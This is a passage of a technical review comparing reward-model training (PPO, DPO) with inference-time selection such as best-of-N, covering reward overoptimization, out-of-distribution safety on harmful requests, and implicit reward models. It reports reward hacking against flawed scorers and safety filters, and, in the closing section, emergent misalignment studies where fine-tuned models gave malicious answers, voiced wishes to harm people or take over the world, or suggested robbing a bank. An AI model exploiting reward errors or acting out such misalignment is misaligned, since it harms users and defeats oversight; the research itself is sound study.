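$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi^*) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_q[r]}{\beta}$$

The distance from the optimum is the shortfall in the reward model's score, divided by $\beta$. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) contains a result of this kind: a model that stays within a KL budget and earns nearly the highest possible reward must be close to the optimal model. So if a trained model and a guided decoder have the same KL divergence and both score close to the maximum, they produce nearly the same responses, and their true quality can't differ much either. If their true quality does differ clearly, at least one of them has spent KL inefficiently. That is a difference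 in degree. (The usual KL formula for best-of-N gives only an upper bound, which blurs the match further.)

Plotting gold score against proxy score made the two methods look much more alike. At first PPO had a lower gold score than best-of-N for the same proxy score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher. These results come from one set-up with mostly default PPO settings, so the higher peak may not generalize. Still, they count against the idea that training necessarily exploits a reward model more severely than selection does.

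Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty, so they were not optimizing toward a shared optimum with $\beta > 0$. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty, it raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. The penalty acted like early stopping, although they warn that this result may depend on the settings.

DPO overoptimizes even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for RL also describes win rates under DPO-style training. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

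### A rare, overrated response

A small example shows how a nearly perfect reward model can go wrong. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and a prompt has three possible responses. The reward model correctly scores the ordinary response at 0.4 and the good one at 0.8. The third response is worthless, perhaps a fluent answer based on an invented source, but the reward model scores it at 1. The base model produces this response once in a thousand tries.

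Best-of-N returns the overrated response whenever it is among the N draws, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^N$. The last three rows of the table give the shared optimum.

| System | Ordinary | Good | Overrated | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.699 | 0.300 | 0.001 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.239 | 0.757 | 0.004 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Best-of-15 | 0.005 | 0.980 | 0.015 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
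| Best-of-100 | 0.000 | 0.905 | 0.095 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.000 | 0.368 | 0.632 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| Shared optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.937 | 0.023 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Shared optimum, β = 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.845 | 0.154 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Shared optimum, β = 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.987 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Best-of-N performs best at N = 15. Beyond that, there are hardly any ordinary responses left to weed out, and extra draws mainly raise the chance that the overrated one appears. The shared optimum also gets better and then worse as $\beta$ shrinks.

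*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a similar example with five responses. When the reward model overrates rare, bad responses, best-of-N raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68 before it falls toward 0.10. With a distribution optimized under an entropy penalty, the true reward peaks at about 0.67 and later drops to 0.40. When the largest error is on a response that is already common, both methods lower the true reward from the start.

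### Regret, reward error and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this picture into a theory. Fix a prompt and write $g$ for the true reward, $r$ for the reward model and $p$ for the base model. Choose a comparator $c$, meaning any distribution over good responses that one would like to match. For a system $q$, the theory uses three quantities:

$$\text{Regret} = \mathbb{E}_{c}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[g], \qquad \varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[(r - g)^2\right], \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim c}\left[\frac{c(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

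Regret is how far the system falls short of the comparator in true reward. The reward error $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical mistake on responses the base model writes. The coverage coefficient $C$ equals 1 if the comparator is the base model and is large if the base model rarely writes responses the comparator gives often, so a high $C$ means poor coverage. In the example above, $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$, and a comparator that always gives the good response has $C = 1/0.3 \approx 3.3$.

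Huang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any attainable $C$ of at least 16, there is a case with reward error at most $\varepsilon$ in which the regret is at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, however much computation the algorithm uses. Intuitively, this is because $\varepsilon$ averages over the base model's typical output. A response with base probability $1/C$ can have a score that is wrong by $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ and still add only $\varepsilon^2$ to the average squared error. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $C = 100$, that allows a mistake of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which an algorithm cannot detect from the scores.

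The result concerns algorithms that work at inference, but the difficulty doesn't seem to depend on frozen weights. RLHF with the same reward model and no new human judgments is no better at distinguishing an excellent rare response from an overrated one.

Best-of-N does worse than this limit, and its failure has a short explanation. A given response appears among N draws with probability at most $N p(y)$, so best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it was. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on the returned responses is therefore at most

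$$\mathbb{E}_q|r - g| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p\left[(q/p)^2\right]} \; \varepsilon \le \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

The regret is then at most about $R_{\max} C/N + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. More draws make it easier to find a good response, which shrinks the first term, but they also produce more responses that the reward model scores unreliably, which increases the second.

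Huang and colleagues construct cases where the regret does grow with $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. They also show that in some cases even the ideal N leaves a regret of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, although the best possible regret is of order $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these are 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N nearly matches the best possible rate if no response is more than a modest number of times as likely under the comparator as under the base model. Tasks with simple right and wrong answers often meet this condition.

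### Pessimism by rejection sampling

The trouble with N is that it controls both how widely the decoder searches and how much it trusts extreme scores. Huang and colleagues' own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, $\frac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_p[(q/p - 1)^2]$, which grows much faster when a response becomes many times more likely than before. The best distribution under this penalty is

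$$q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x) \, \max\left(0, \frac{r(x, y) - \lambda(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. A response's weight now grows linearly with its reward instead of exponentially.

To sample from this distribution, the algorithm draws N responses from the base model, scores them and finds the $\lambda$ for which their average weight is 1. It then goes through a list of draws, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, $(R_{\max} - \lambda)/\beta$, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw without checking it.

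In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is about 0.47. The algorithm never accepts the ordinary response, accepts the good one 62% of the time and always accepts the overrated one. But the good response is drawn 300 times as often as the overrated one, so it makes up 99.5% of what the algorithm returns. The average true reward is 0.796, higher than any in the table. The algorithm stops after about five draws on average, and allowing it a million would change almost nothing, because it doesn't search for the highest score.

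The value of $\beta$ still matters, because at $\beta = 0.001$ the overrated response would make up 20% of the output. Huang and colleagues prove that the right $\beta$, about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, brings the regret within a constant factor of the theoretical limit, and that drawing more responses never raises it above that bound. But developers don't know $\varepsilon$ or $C$, so they have to tune $\beta$ by experiment.

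The linear weights also let sampling work with far fewer draws. When nearly every response scores $10\beta$ below the maximum, the χ² version takes about 11 draws, while the KL-regularized optimum takes about 22,000.

In tests of the small model Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics problems, best-of-8,192 with the weakest of four reward models was about 5.6% less accurate than the base model. InferenceTimePessimism with the same reward model was 0.9% more accurate than the base model, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-8,192 gained 13.1% and pessimism gained 12.4%. These comparisons somewhat favor pessimism, because the researchers picked the best $\beta$ for it but left N fixed at 8,192.

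The same idea exists as a training method, χPO, which Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) introduced in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. It changes one line of DPO to add χ² regularization. This small change is enough because DPO relies on the fact that, at the KL-regularized optimum, differences in reward equal $\beta$ times differences in $\log(q/p)$. Under the χ² penalty, they equal $\beta$ times differences in $q/p$ wherever $q$ is positive. χPO's guarantee against overoptimization depends on coverage of the comparator, much like the one for InferenceTimePessimism.

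The χPO paper also shows that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization. A theorem that Ichihara and colleagues apply to best-of-N helps explain why. Maximizing reward with a KL penalty is the same as maximizing it under the worst error $\Delta$ that satisfies $\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, e^{\Delta(y)/\beta} \le 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the overrated response in the example alone contributes $0.001 \times e^{10} \approx 22$ to this sum, which is above the limit of 1, so the penalty's protection doesn't cover an error that large.

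### Reward hacking at inference in later work

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defends best-of-N, though Block also co-wrote the 2025 critique. The 2026 paper measures win rate, the share of comparisons that a response wins against one from the base model, instead of average true reward, and it measures the reward model's error by how often that model picks the wrong winner. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the χ² method can be much worse than the best alternative.

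Best-of-N still degrades when N is too large. As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses and returning a random one from the top $1/M$ by score. Whatever N is, no response can become much more than $M$ times as likely as it was under the original model. In the three-response example, choosing from the top quarter returns the overrated response about 0.4% of the time. Sriraman and Block's result is less reassuring when a few responses could do serious harm, because it uses win rate, which is a sensible measure of everyday quality but counts a disastrous answer as just one loss.

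*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that χ² regularization is too conservative in practice, rejecting better responses that are only slightly unusual. Its own method, also based on pessimism, kept improving as N grew. HedgeTune, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), searches for the value of N or $\beta$ at which true reward peaks. Wang and colleagues build on it by fitting separate weights for the base model and each reward model to a small set of responses with known true rewards. A weight can become negative, which helps if a reward model tends to prefer wrong answers.

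Safety filters have the same weakness. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies decoders that sample N responses, discard those a learned filter classifies as unsafe, and return the one with the highest reward among the rest. The filter misses some unsafe responses. If those also tend to have high rewards, a larger N makes the decoder more likely to return one.

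*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests selection among 75 candidates in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. A softer form of selection, soft best-of-N, reduced reward hacking modestly. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every kind of scoring error.

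Dropping the single reward number doesn't remove the problem either. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) allow group preferences to be cyclic, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Their decoders search for a mix of responses that no other response reliably beats. The bound on the shortfall is still proportional to the preference model's error times a coverage coefficient, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

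### A fault in the shared target

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, come closest to testing whether overoptimization depends on the method. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested best-of-N and "exponential tilting", which applies the formula for $\pi^*$ directly to a pool of 8,192 responses per prompt and so stands in for a perfectly trained RLHF model. With either method, the highest achievable gold score grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. When the labels had no noise, this relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and the two methods' figures never differed by more than 0.2 percentage points.

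They also prove a ceiling on the average gain in true reward, in a simplified model where rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{Gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \log(1 + 2sM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence from the base model and $s$ is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt. The bound covers any system that learns about quality only from those comparisons, whether it uses them in training or at decoding. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the bound, and more data raises it slowly. With $s = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%. The experiments didn't include actual policy training, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

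Overoptimization therefore seems to come from the reward model and the target, so it isn't a difference in kind between training and decoding. If both methods reached $\pi^*$ on the training prompts, they would return the overrated response equally often. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise describes best-of-N as worsening the same misspecification problem that RLHF has. The same remedy, χ² regularization, also works in both training and decoding.

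In practice the methods can still differ greatly in how much more likely they can make a response. If the base model writes a response one time in a billion, best-of-N with N = 1,000 can return it at most one time in a million. PPO without a KL penalty has no such limit, because each step can build on the last until a very rare response becomes common. Some guided decoders can also produce very large increases. A token-by-token decoder that doubles the probability of each of 50 tokens makes the whole response about $10^{15}$ times as likely. For this kind of failure, the limit on how much more likely a response can become matters more than whether the reward model acts on the weights or on the output.

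## The same reward model on unfamiliar prompts

Even a perfectly trained RLHF model need not match an exact decoder on prompts outside its training set. A good place to look for a difference in kind is therefore out-of-distribution prompts, which come from a different source than the training data. Two studies have tested both methods on such prompts with the same reward model.

### Summaries and instructions

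In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) compared the methods on two tasks, starting from LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on demonstrations. For summarization, they trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. They used it to train the fine-tuned model further with PPO at $\beta = 0.05$ and, separately, to pick the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model. The unfamiliar prompts were CNN and Daily Mail articles, and GPT-4 compared each system's summaries with reference summaries.

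Best-of-16 beat the PPO model, and the PPO model beat the base model, on both Reddit posts and news articles. All three did worse on the news articles, by similar amounts. The reward model predicted human choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news summaries. Human raters also agree with one another less often about news summaries (about 66% of the time, compared with 70% for Reddit summaries), so Kirk and colleagues think the reward model may be no less reliable there. They argue that if both the reward model and the base model had deteriorated, the losses would have compounded and best-of-16 would have fallen further than the base model. Because it fell by a similar amount, they attribute the whole decline to the base model and conclude that its ability to generalize limits best-of-N.

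For instruction following, they used models that Dubois and colleagues had trained from LLaMA-7B. Here the order reversed, and the PPO model beat best-of-16 on familiar instructions, on AlpacaEval and on Sequential Instructions, a set of multi-step requests (for instance, to summarize the history of the Cold War, explain its outcome and discuss its significance). The PPO model's performance held up especially well on the multi-step requests.

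Within each task, the method that did better on familiar prompts also did better on unfamiliar ones. This suggests that the task and the details of training mattered more than the novelty of the prompts. Kirk and colleagues did not investigate the reversal between tasks, but they note that the training procedures differed. For summarization, they froze 80% of the layers in every network they trained, which restricts how PPO can change a model.

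The summarization PPO model also seems to have been some way from the shared optimum. As $\beta$ grows, the optimum approaches the base model, whose summaries of a given post were much more varied than the PPO model's. But when Kirk and colleagues raised $\beta$, the trained model's summaries became less varied.

Kirk and colleagues also ran a summarization experiment with OPT models of 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They split the Reddit data by length, sentiment or forum, trained on one part and tested on both. A reward model trained on the unsplit data graded the summaries. Best-of-N's score dropped less than PPO's on the unfamiliar part, and it overtook PPO in absolute score above 2.7 billion parameters. However, for several runs at the two largest sizes, they tried only one PPO learning rate because of the cost. They don't expect this to have affected the results, but PPO may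 have been poorly tuned at the sizes where it fell behind.

GPT-4's ratings of news summaries deserve some caution too. In a check on 25 articles, human raters preferred the base model's summaries to the reference 30% of the time, and the PPO model's summaries also 30% of the time. With GPT-4 as the rater, the rates were 8% for the base model and 24% for the PPO model.

### Harmful requests

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, found a much larger gap between the two methods. Their base model was LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on ordinary instructions with no safety data. For the alignment step, they combined about 9,700 ordinary instruction examples with about 10,800 safety examples from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They trained one reward model on this mixture and used it for both PPO and best-of-16.

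They also trained the base model with DPO, KTO and ORPO, three methods that need no reward model. KTO learns from individual responses marked desirable or undesirable, and ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

Llama-3.1-70B compared each response to a harmful request with a safe reference answer and flagged the ones that gave harmful help. It agreed with human raters 98.4% of the time. The table shows how often each system answered harmful requests when sampling at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged.

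| System | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails (unfamiliar) | DataAdvisor (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

Best-of-16 and PPO are within three percentage points of each other on familiar requests but 72 points apart on DataAdvisor. The obvious reading is that safety carries over to new prompts only when it is trained into the weights rather than imposed at decoding.

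KTO and ORPO also changed the weights, but both resulting models answered more than a third of the DataAdvisor requests. DPO's success also depended on the base model. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen2, the DPO model answered 7% of familiar harmful requests and 42% of the requests in each unfamiliar set.

An unfamiliar prompt set can also be hard for one system and easy for another. DataAdvisor was the hardest set for the base model but the easiest for PPO, which refused DataAdvisor's requests more reliably than those in PKU-SafeRLHF. Perhaps DataAdvisor's requests are openly harmful, so a model that has learned to refuse at all can easily recognize them.

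On harmless prompts the order changed. Janiak and colleagues measured how often a system's answer was at least as accurate and complete as the reference. PPO led best-of-16 on familiar instructions, by 77.6% to 75.6%, but best-of-16 led on the unfamiliar sets, by 62.6% to 58.9% on AlpacaEval and by 82.9% to 75.4% on Sequential Instructions. The lead on Sequential Instructions should carry less weight than its size suggests, because the study's tables give two different scores for PPO on that set at temperature 0.1, 74.5% and 84.2%. Still, these results don't support a general rule that decoding with a reward model fails on new prompts.

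The two systems also differed on familiar prompts. The judge rated 61% of the base model's answers at least as concise as the reference, compared with 62% of PPO's and 51% of best-of-16's. Only selection made the answers wordier, although both methods used the same reward model. So at least one of them was probably well short of the shared optimum even on familiar prompts.

### What sixteen samples can offer

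Best-of-16 can return a safe answer only if the base model writes one. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that a single response to prompt $x$ is safe. The probability that at least one of 16 responses is safe is

$$1 - (1 - s(x))^{16}$$

On DataAdvisor, the base model's average safety rate was 8.7%. If every prompt had this rate, about 77% of prompts would produce at least one safe candidate out of 16. The rate varies between prompts, which can only lower this figure, because the chance of getting at least one safe candidate rises steeply with the safety rate at first and then levels off (Jensen's inequality). So best-of-16 could achieve at most about 77% safety, even with a perfect reward model. The same calculation gives upper limits close to 100% for the other sets.

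| | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's safe answers | 80.5% | 41.9% | 8.7% |
| Ceiling for best-of-16 | about 100% | about 100% | 77% |
| Best-of-16's safe answers | 92.0% | 54.7% | 26.1% |

Best-of-16 gave safe answers to only 26% of the DataAdvisor requests, far below the ceiling. One possible explanation is that the reward model chose poorly. Assuming all prompts were alike, it picked a safe candidate for only about a third of the prompts that had one. That is better than the 11% expected from random choice, but poor for a model trained partly on safety comparisons.

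Alternatively, most prompts may have had no safe candidate. If the base model had a one-in-three chance of answering safely on 26% of the prompts and almost no chance on the rest, its average would still be 8.7%. A perfect reward model would then select safe answers for 26% of the prompts, as observed. The BeaverTails result fits a similar explanation, in which the base model almost never responds safely to 45% of the prompts and responds safely to the others about 77% of the time. A model with no safety training might well behave like this, refusing a few kinds of request and complying with everything else.

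The published averages don't show how much each of the two explanations contributes, but results at a lower temperature show that the available candidates mattered. At temperature 0.1, the 16 responses to a prompt are nearly alike, so choosing among them makes little difference. Best-of-16 answered 88.1% of the DataAdvisor requests at that temperature, compared with 73.9% at temperature 1.0, while the base model's own rate hardly changed (91.4% and 91.3%).

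One part of the comparison needs no further data. PPO's 98% safety rate on DataAdvisor is above the 77% ceiling, so no reward model, however accurate, could have let best-of-16 match it. The difference in KL divergence leads to the same conclusion. To raise the average safety rate from 8.7% to 98%, any system must move from the base model by at least

$$0.98 \log \frac{0.98}{0.087} + 0.02 \log \frac{0.02}{0.913} \approx 2.3 \text{ nats}$$

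Best-of-16 can diverge from the base model by at most 1.8 nats. Janiak and colleagues tuned PPO's penalty to keep its divergence below 6 nats because wrongful refusals rose steeply at higher values. Best-of-N would need about 1,100 samples before its limit reached 6 nats. It might match PPO with far fewer, since 43 would be enough if the base model were equally likely to answer every prompt safely and the reward model were perfect. But if the base model almost never writes a safe answer to most of these requests, even 1,100 samples would leave many of them without one. Theoretical work on coverage, discussed in connection with overoptimization, describes the same limit in general terms.

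In theory, an exact decoder would not have this trouble. The PPO run used a penalty coefficient of 0.4. If we treat this as $\beta$ and again assume that all prompts are alike, the shared optimum reaches 98% safety when the reward model scores safe answers about 2.5 points above harmful ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that margin corresponds to a 92% predicted preference for the safe answer, which is high but not implausible. An exact decoder might therefore have refused as often as PPO did, in which case the 72-point gap would be a difference in degree.

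The PPO model never used the reward model on these requests, so its success doesn't show that the reward model scored them correctly. During training, the reward model scored refusals of PKU-SafeRLHF requests higher, and the PPO model learned to refuse, which carried over to DataAdvisor. That could happen even if the reward model's scores on DataAdvisor were useless. If they were, even an exact decoder using them would fail where the PPO model succeeded, so better sampling would not close the gap. This would be a difference in kind, but Janiak and colleagues' results don't show whether it exists.

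### What a matched experiment would need

To separate these possibilities, both methods would have to start with the same target and training prompts. The decoder should approximate $\pi^*$ closely, for example through soft best-of-N with thousands of draws. Before testing unfamiliar prompts, the researchers would check that the two systems have similar average rewards, KL divergences, response lengths and refusal rates on held-out familiar prompts. Without that check, a gap on unfamiliar prompts might have already existed on familiar ones.

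They would then measure how often the base model writes a safe answer to each unfamiliar prompt. If it does so once in a hundred tries, 300 draws have a 95% chance of including one. On prompts where both safe and unsafe answers appear, they could count how often the reward model scores the safe one higher. These measurements would show how much of the failure comes from a shortage of safe answers and how much from the reward model's scoring, rather than attributing all of it to one or the other.

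A test that takes much less work would help a lot. For each request that PPO refused and best-of-16 answered, the reward model could score PPO's refusal alongside the 16 candidates. If the refusal scores highest, best-of-16 failed because the base model didn't write it. If a harmful answer scores higher, the reward model has failed on that prompt.

The experiment would also need harmless prompts that sound dangerous, because a system that refused everything would look perfectly safe if tested only on harmful requests. In Janiak and colleagues' data, PPO wrongly refused 5.2% of AlpacaEval prompts at temperature 1.0, compared with 1.5% for best-of-16. The experiment would need several training runs too, because models that behave alike on familiar prompts can behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

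If the trained model and the decoder behaved alike on familiar prompts but differently on new ones, even though the decoder still sampled accurately there, that would be evidence of a difference in kind. The difference wouldn't necessarily favor training, since a trained habit can carry over to prompts where it does harm, and some effects of narrow training on unrelated behavior are bad.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

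A related experiment makes the two sides easier to match. Like DPO, it relies on the fact that differences in reward at the shared optimum equal $\beta$ times differences in $\log(\pi^*/p)$. Any trained model $\pi$ can therefore also score responses, with $\beta \log(\pi/p)$ as its *implicit* reward. If $\pi$ matched $\pi^*$ on every prompt, it would rank responses exactly as the reward model does. An *explicit* reward model computes the score separately, by applying one extra layer to the network's internal representation of the whole response. Researchers can train both kinds on the same preference pairs, using DPO for the implicit kind, and compare their rankings on new data.

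In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared explicit and implicit reward models, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On familiar data the two kinds did about equally well, with explicit models winning 52% of comparisons. On data from other sources, explicit models won more than 90% of comparisons, and the implicit models' accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by up to 7. The explicit models also did better when only the source of the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the source of the responses changed.

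Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that the result depends on whether the wording or the subject changes. They trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on either general chat or mathematics. A *token-level shift* changes the wording, for instance through paraphrase or translation, but keeps the subject similar. A *domain shift* changes the subject, such as from chat to mathematics and code. The table shows how often each kind of reward model ranked the better response first.

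| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Familiar | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Familiar | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The mathematics results come closest to a matched comparison because both kinds of model learned the familiar data equally well. But on mathematics problems from another benchmark, the explicit model was almost perfect, while the implicit one performed close to chance.

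Razin and colleagues explain the difference by following a single training step. Suppose the step uses a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, and let $h$ be the network's internal representation of a prompt and response together. If the representations stay fixed, an explicit model's score for some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g \, \langle h_{\bar x, \bar y}, \; h_{x, y^+} - h_{x, y^-} \rangle$$

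where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. The angle brackets denote an inner product, so the score rises when the new response's representation aligns better with the preferred response than with the rejected one. The words themselves matter only through the representation, which tends to capture meaning.

In an implicit reward model, raising a response's reward means making its particular tokens more probable. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so other tokens become less probable. Synonyms that could have appeared in the same place can lose a good deal of probability, so training on "Yes" can lower the score of "Sure".

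They saw this happen in a small experiment. The prompts asked whether a model agreed with a statement, and training favored four fixed ways of agreeing over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward model learned these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models about 2% of the time. The implicit models did far worse than guessing, so training must have pushed their scores for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

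These results show that preferences stored in a model's token probabilities can generalize differently from those stored in a separate scorer, but not that decoding generalizes better than training. After chat training, the implicit reward models did better under domain shift, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. GenARM's reward model also scores responses by their token log-probabilities, so GenARM may share the sensitivity to wording even though its base model stays frozen.

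Ranking accuracy also doesn't determine how a model behaves. DPO produced one of the two safest models on DataAdvisor in Janiak and colleagues' LLaMA experiment. To refuse a request, a model only has to give high probability to some refusal, and it can do that even if it misranks pairs of responses it would rarely write.

### Whether scoring is easier to learn than writing

Another argument for keeping a separate reward model is that recognizing a good response may be easier than producing one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) develops this idea to explain why training a separate reward model often helps in practice. If reward models and language models could represent exactly the same preferences and optimization were perfect, RLHF and DPO would have the same solution, and the separate model would gain nothing.

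The experiments behind this claim compare ordinary DPO with an online version on Reddit summarization. In online DPO, the model writes 25 summaries of each post, a reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on that pair. The reward model was trained on the same human preferences as ordinary DPO, so it added no new human judgments. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports that a 1.4-billion-parameter model's summaries beat human-written ones 26.2% of the time before preference training, 49.7% after DPO and 56.1% after online DPO.

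The proposed explanation is a *generator–verifier gap*. If the rule for judging summaries is simpler than the procedure for writing good ones, a network can learn the rule from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then only has to find a policy that scores well under that rule, instead of searching among all policies for one that fits the preferences.

Three results support this. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model selected among the outputs of a 6.9-billion-parameter model about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model did. When the summaries were two words long and took little planning to write, online DPO's advantage shrank to 1.3 points (23.2% against 21.9%). The advantage disappeared when the reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary. Judging overlap requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it.

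Razin and colleagues dispute one extension of the argument, that implicit reward models rank responses poorly because they must learn to generate responses as well as judge them. They prove that an implicit model can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while making correct responses at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as before training. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. A model that originally solved a problem once in a trillion attempts could then score every correct solution above every incorrect one and still produce a correct one at most once in about 45 million attempts.

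Razin and colleagues confirmed this with a task whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. The task is to find a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward models told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new examples, slightly better than the explicit models' 98.0%, yet they never generated a valid route. So the generator–verifier gap doesn't explain the difference in ranking accuracy, although Razin and colleagues accept that it may help explain why RLHF often outperforms DPO.

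The gap has limited bearing on the choice between training and decoding. RLHF and guided decoding both use a separate reward model, so both can benefit if scoring is easier to learn. But RLHF then has to use the scores to train a policy on the training prompts, and that policy has to generalize. Guided decoding needs only the reward model to generalize, provided that the base model produces outputs worth selecting.

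Kirk and colleagues suggest that best-of-N might generalize better on toxicity, for example, because spotting toxic text is probably easier than never writing it. But in Janiak and colleagues' experiment, best-of-16 fell furthest behind PPO on safety. Even a perfect detector of harmful answers would have left at least 23% of the DataAdvisor requests without a safe response, because the base model would not have written one in 16 tries.

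## Narrow training with broad effects

In Janiak and colleagues' experiment, PPO trained a model to refuse harmful requests, and the refusals carried over to requests from another source. Bad behavior can also spread. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts. In theory, guided decoding toward the same narrow goal should not have this effect.

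### From insecure code to malicious answers

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. However, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that training on the same flawed code doesn't cause broad misalignment if the users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code.

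Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that narrow training on subjects other than code can also cause broad misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, with 6,000 questions in each. Every incorrect set caused misalignment on 44 unrelated test prompts, and the matching sets of correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

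The rate of misaligned replies varies widely. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 1,000 harmful medical or financial answers. They found that 1.2% to 8% of the models' replies to open-ended questions were misaligned, which they describe as comparable to the original insecure-code result. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues reached 40% with a 14-billion-parameter model that still wrote coherently 99% of the time.

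### The same effect from a reward

In these experiments the models imitated finished answers, which carry much more information than RLHF's scores. To test whether a score is enough, Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning on coding, health, law and car maintenance. They used graders that rewarded some models for inaccurate answers and others for accurate ones. The models rewarded for inaccuracy became more misaligned as training went on, especially when they started from a version of o3-mini without safety training. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single number can have this effect because the model already has an internal representation of misaligned behavior for the reward to act on.

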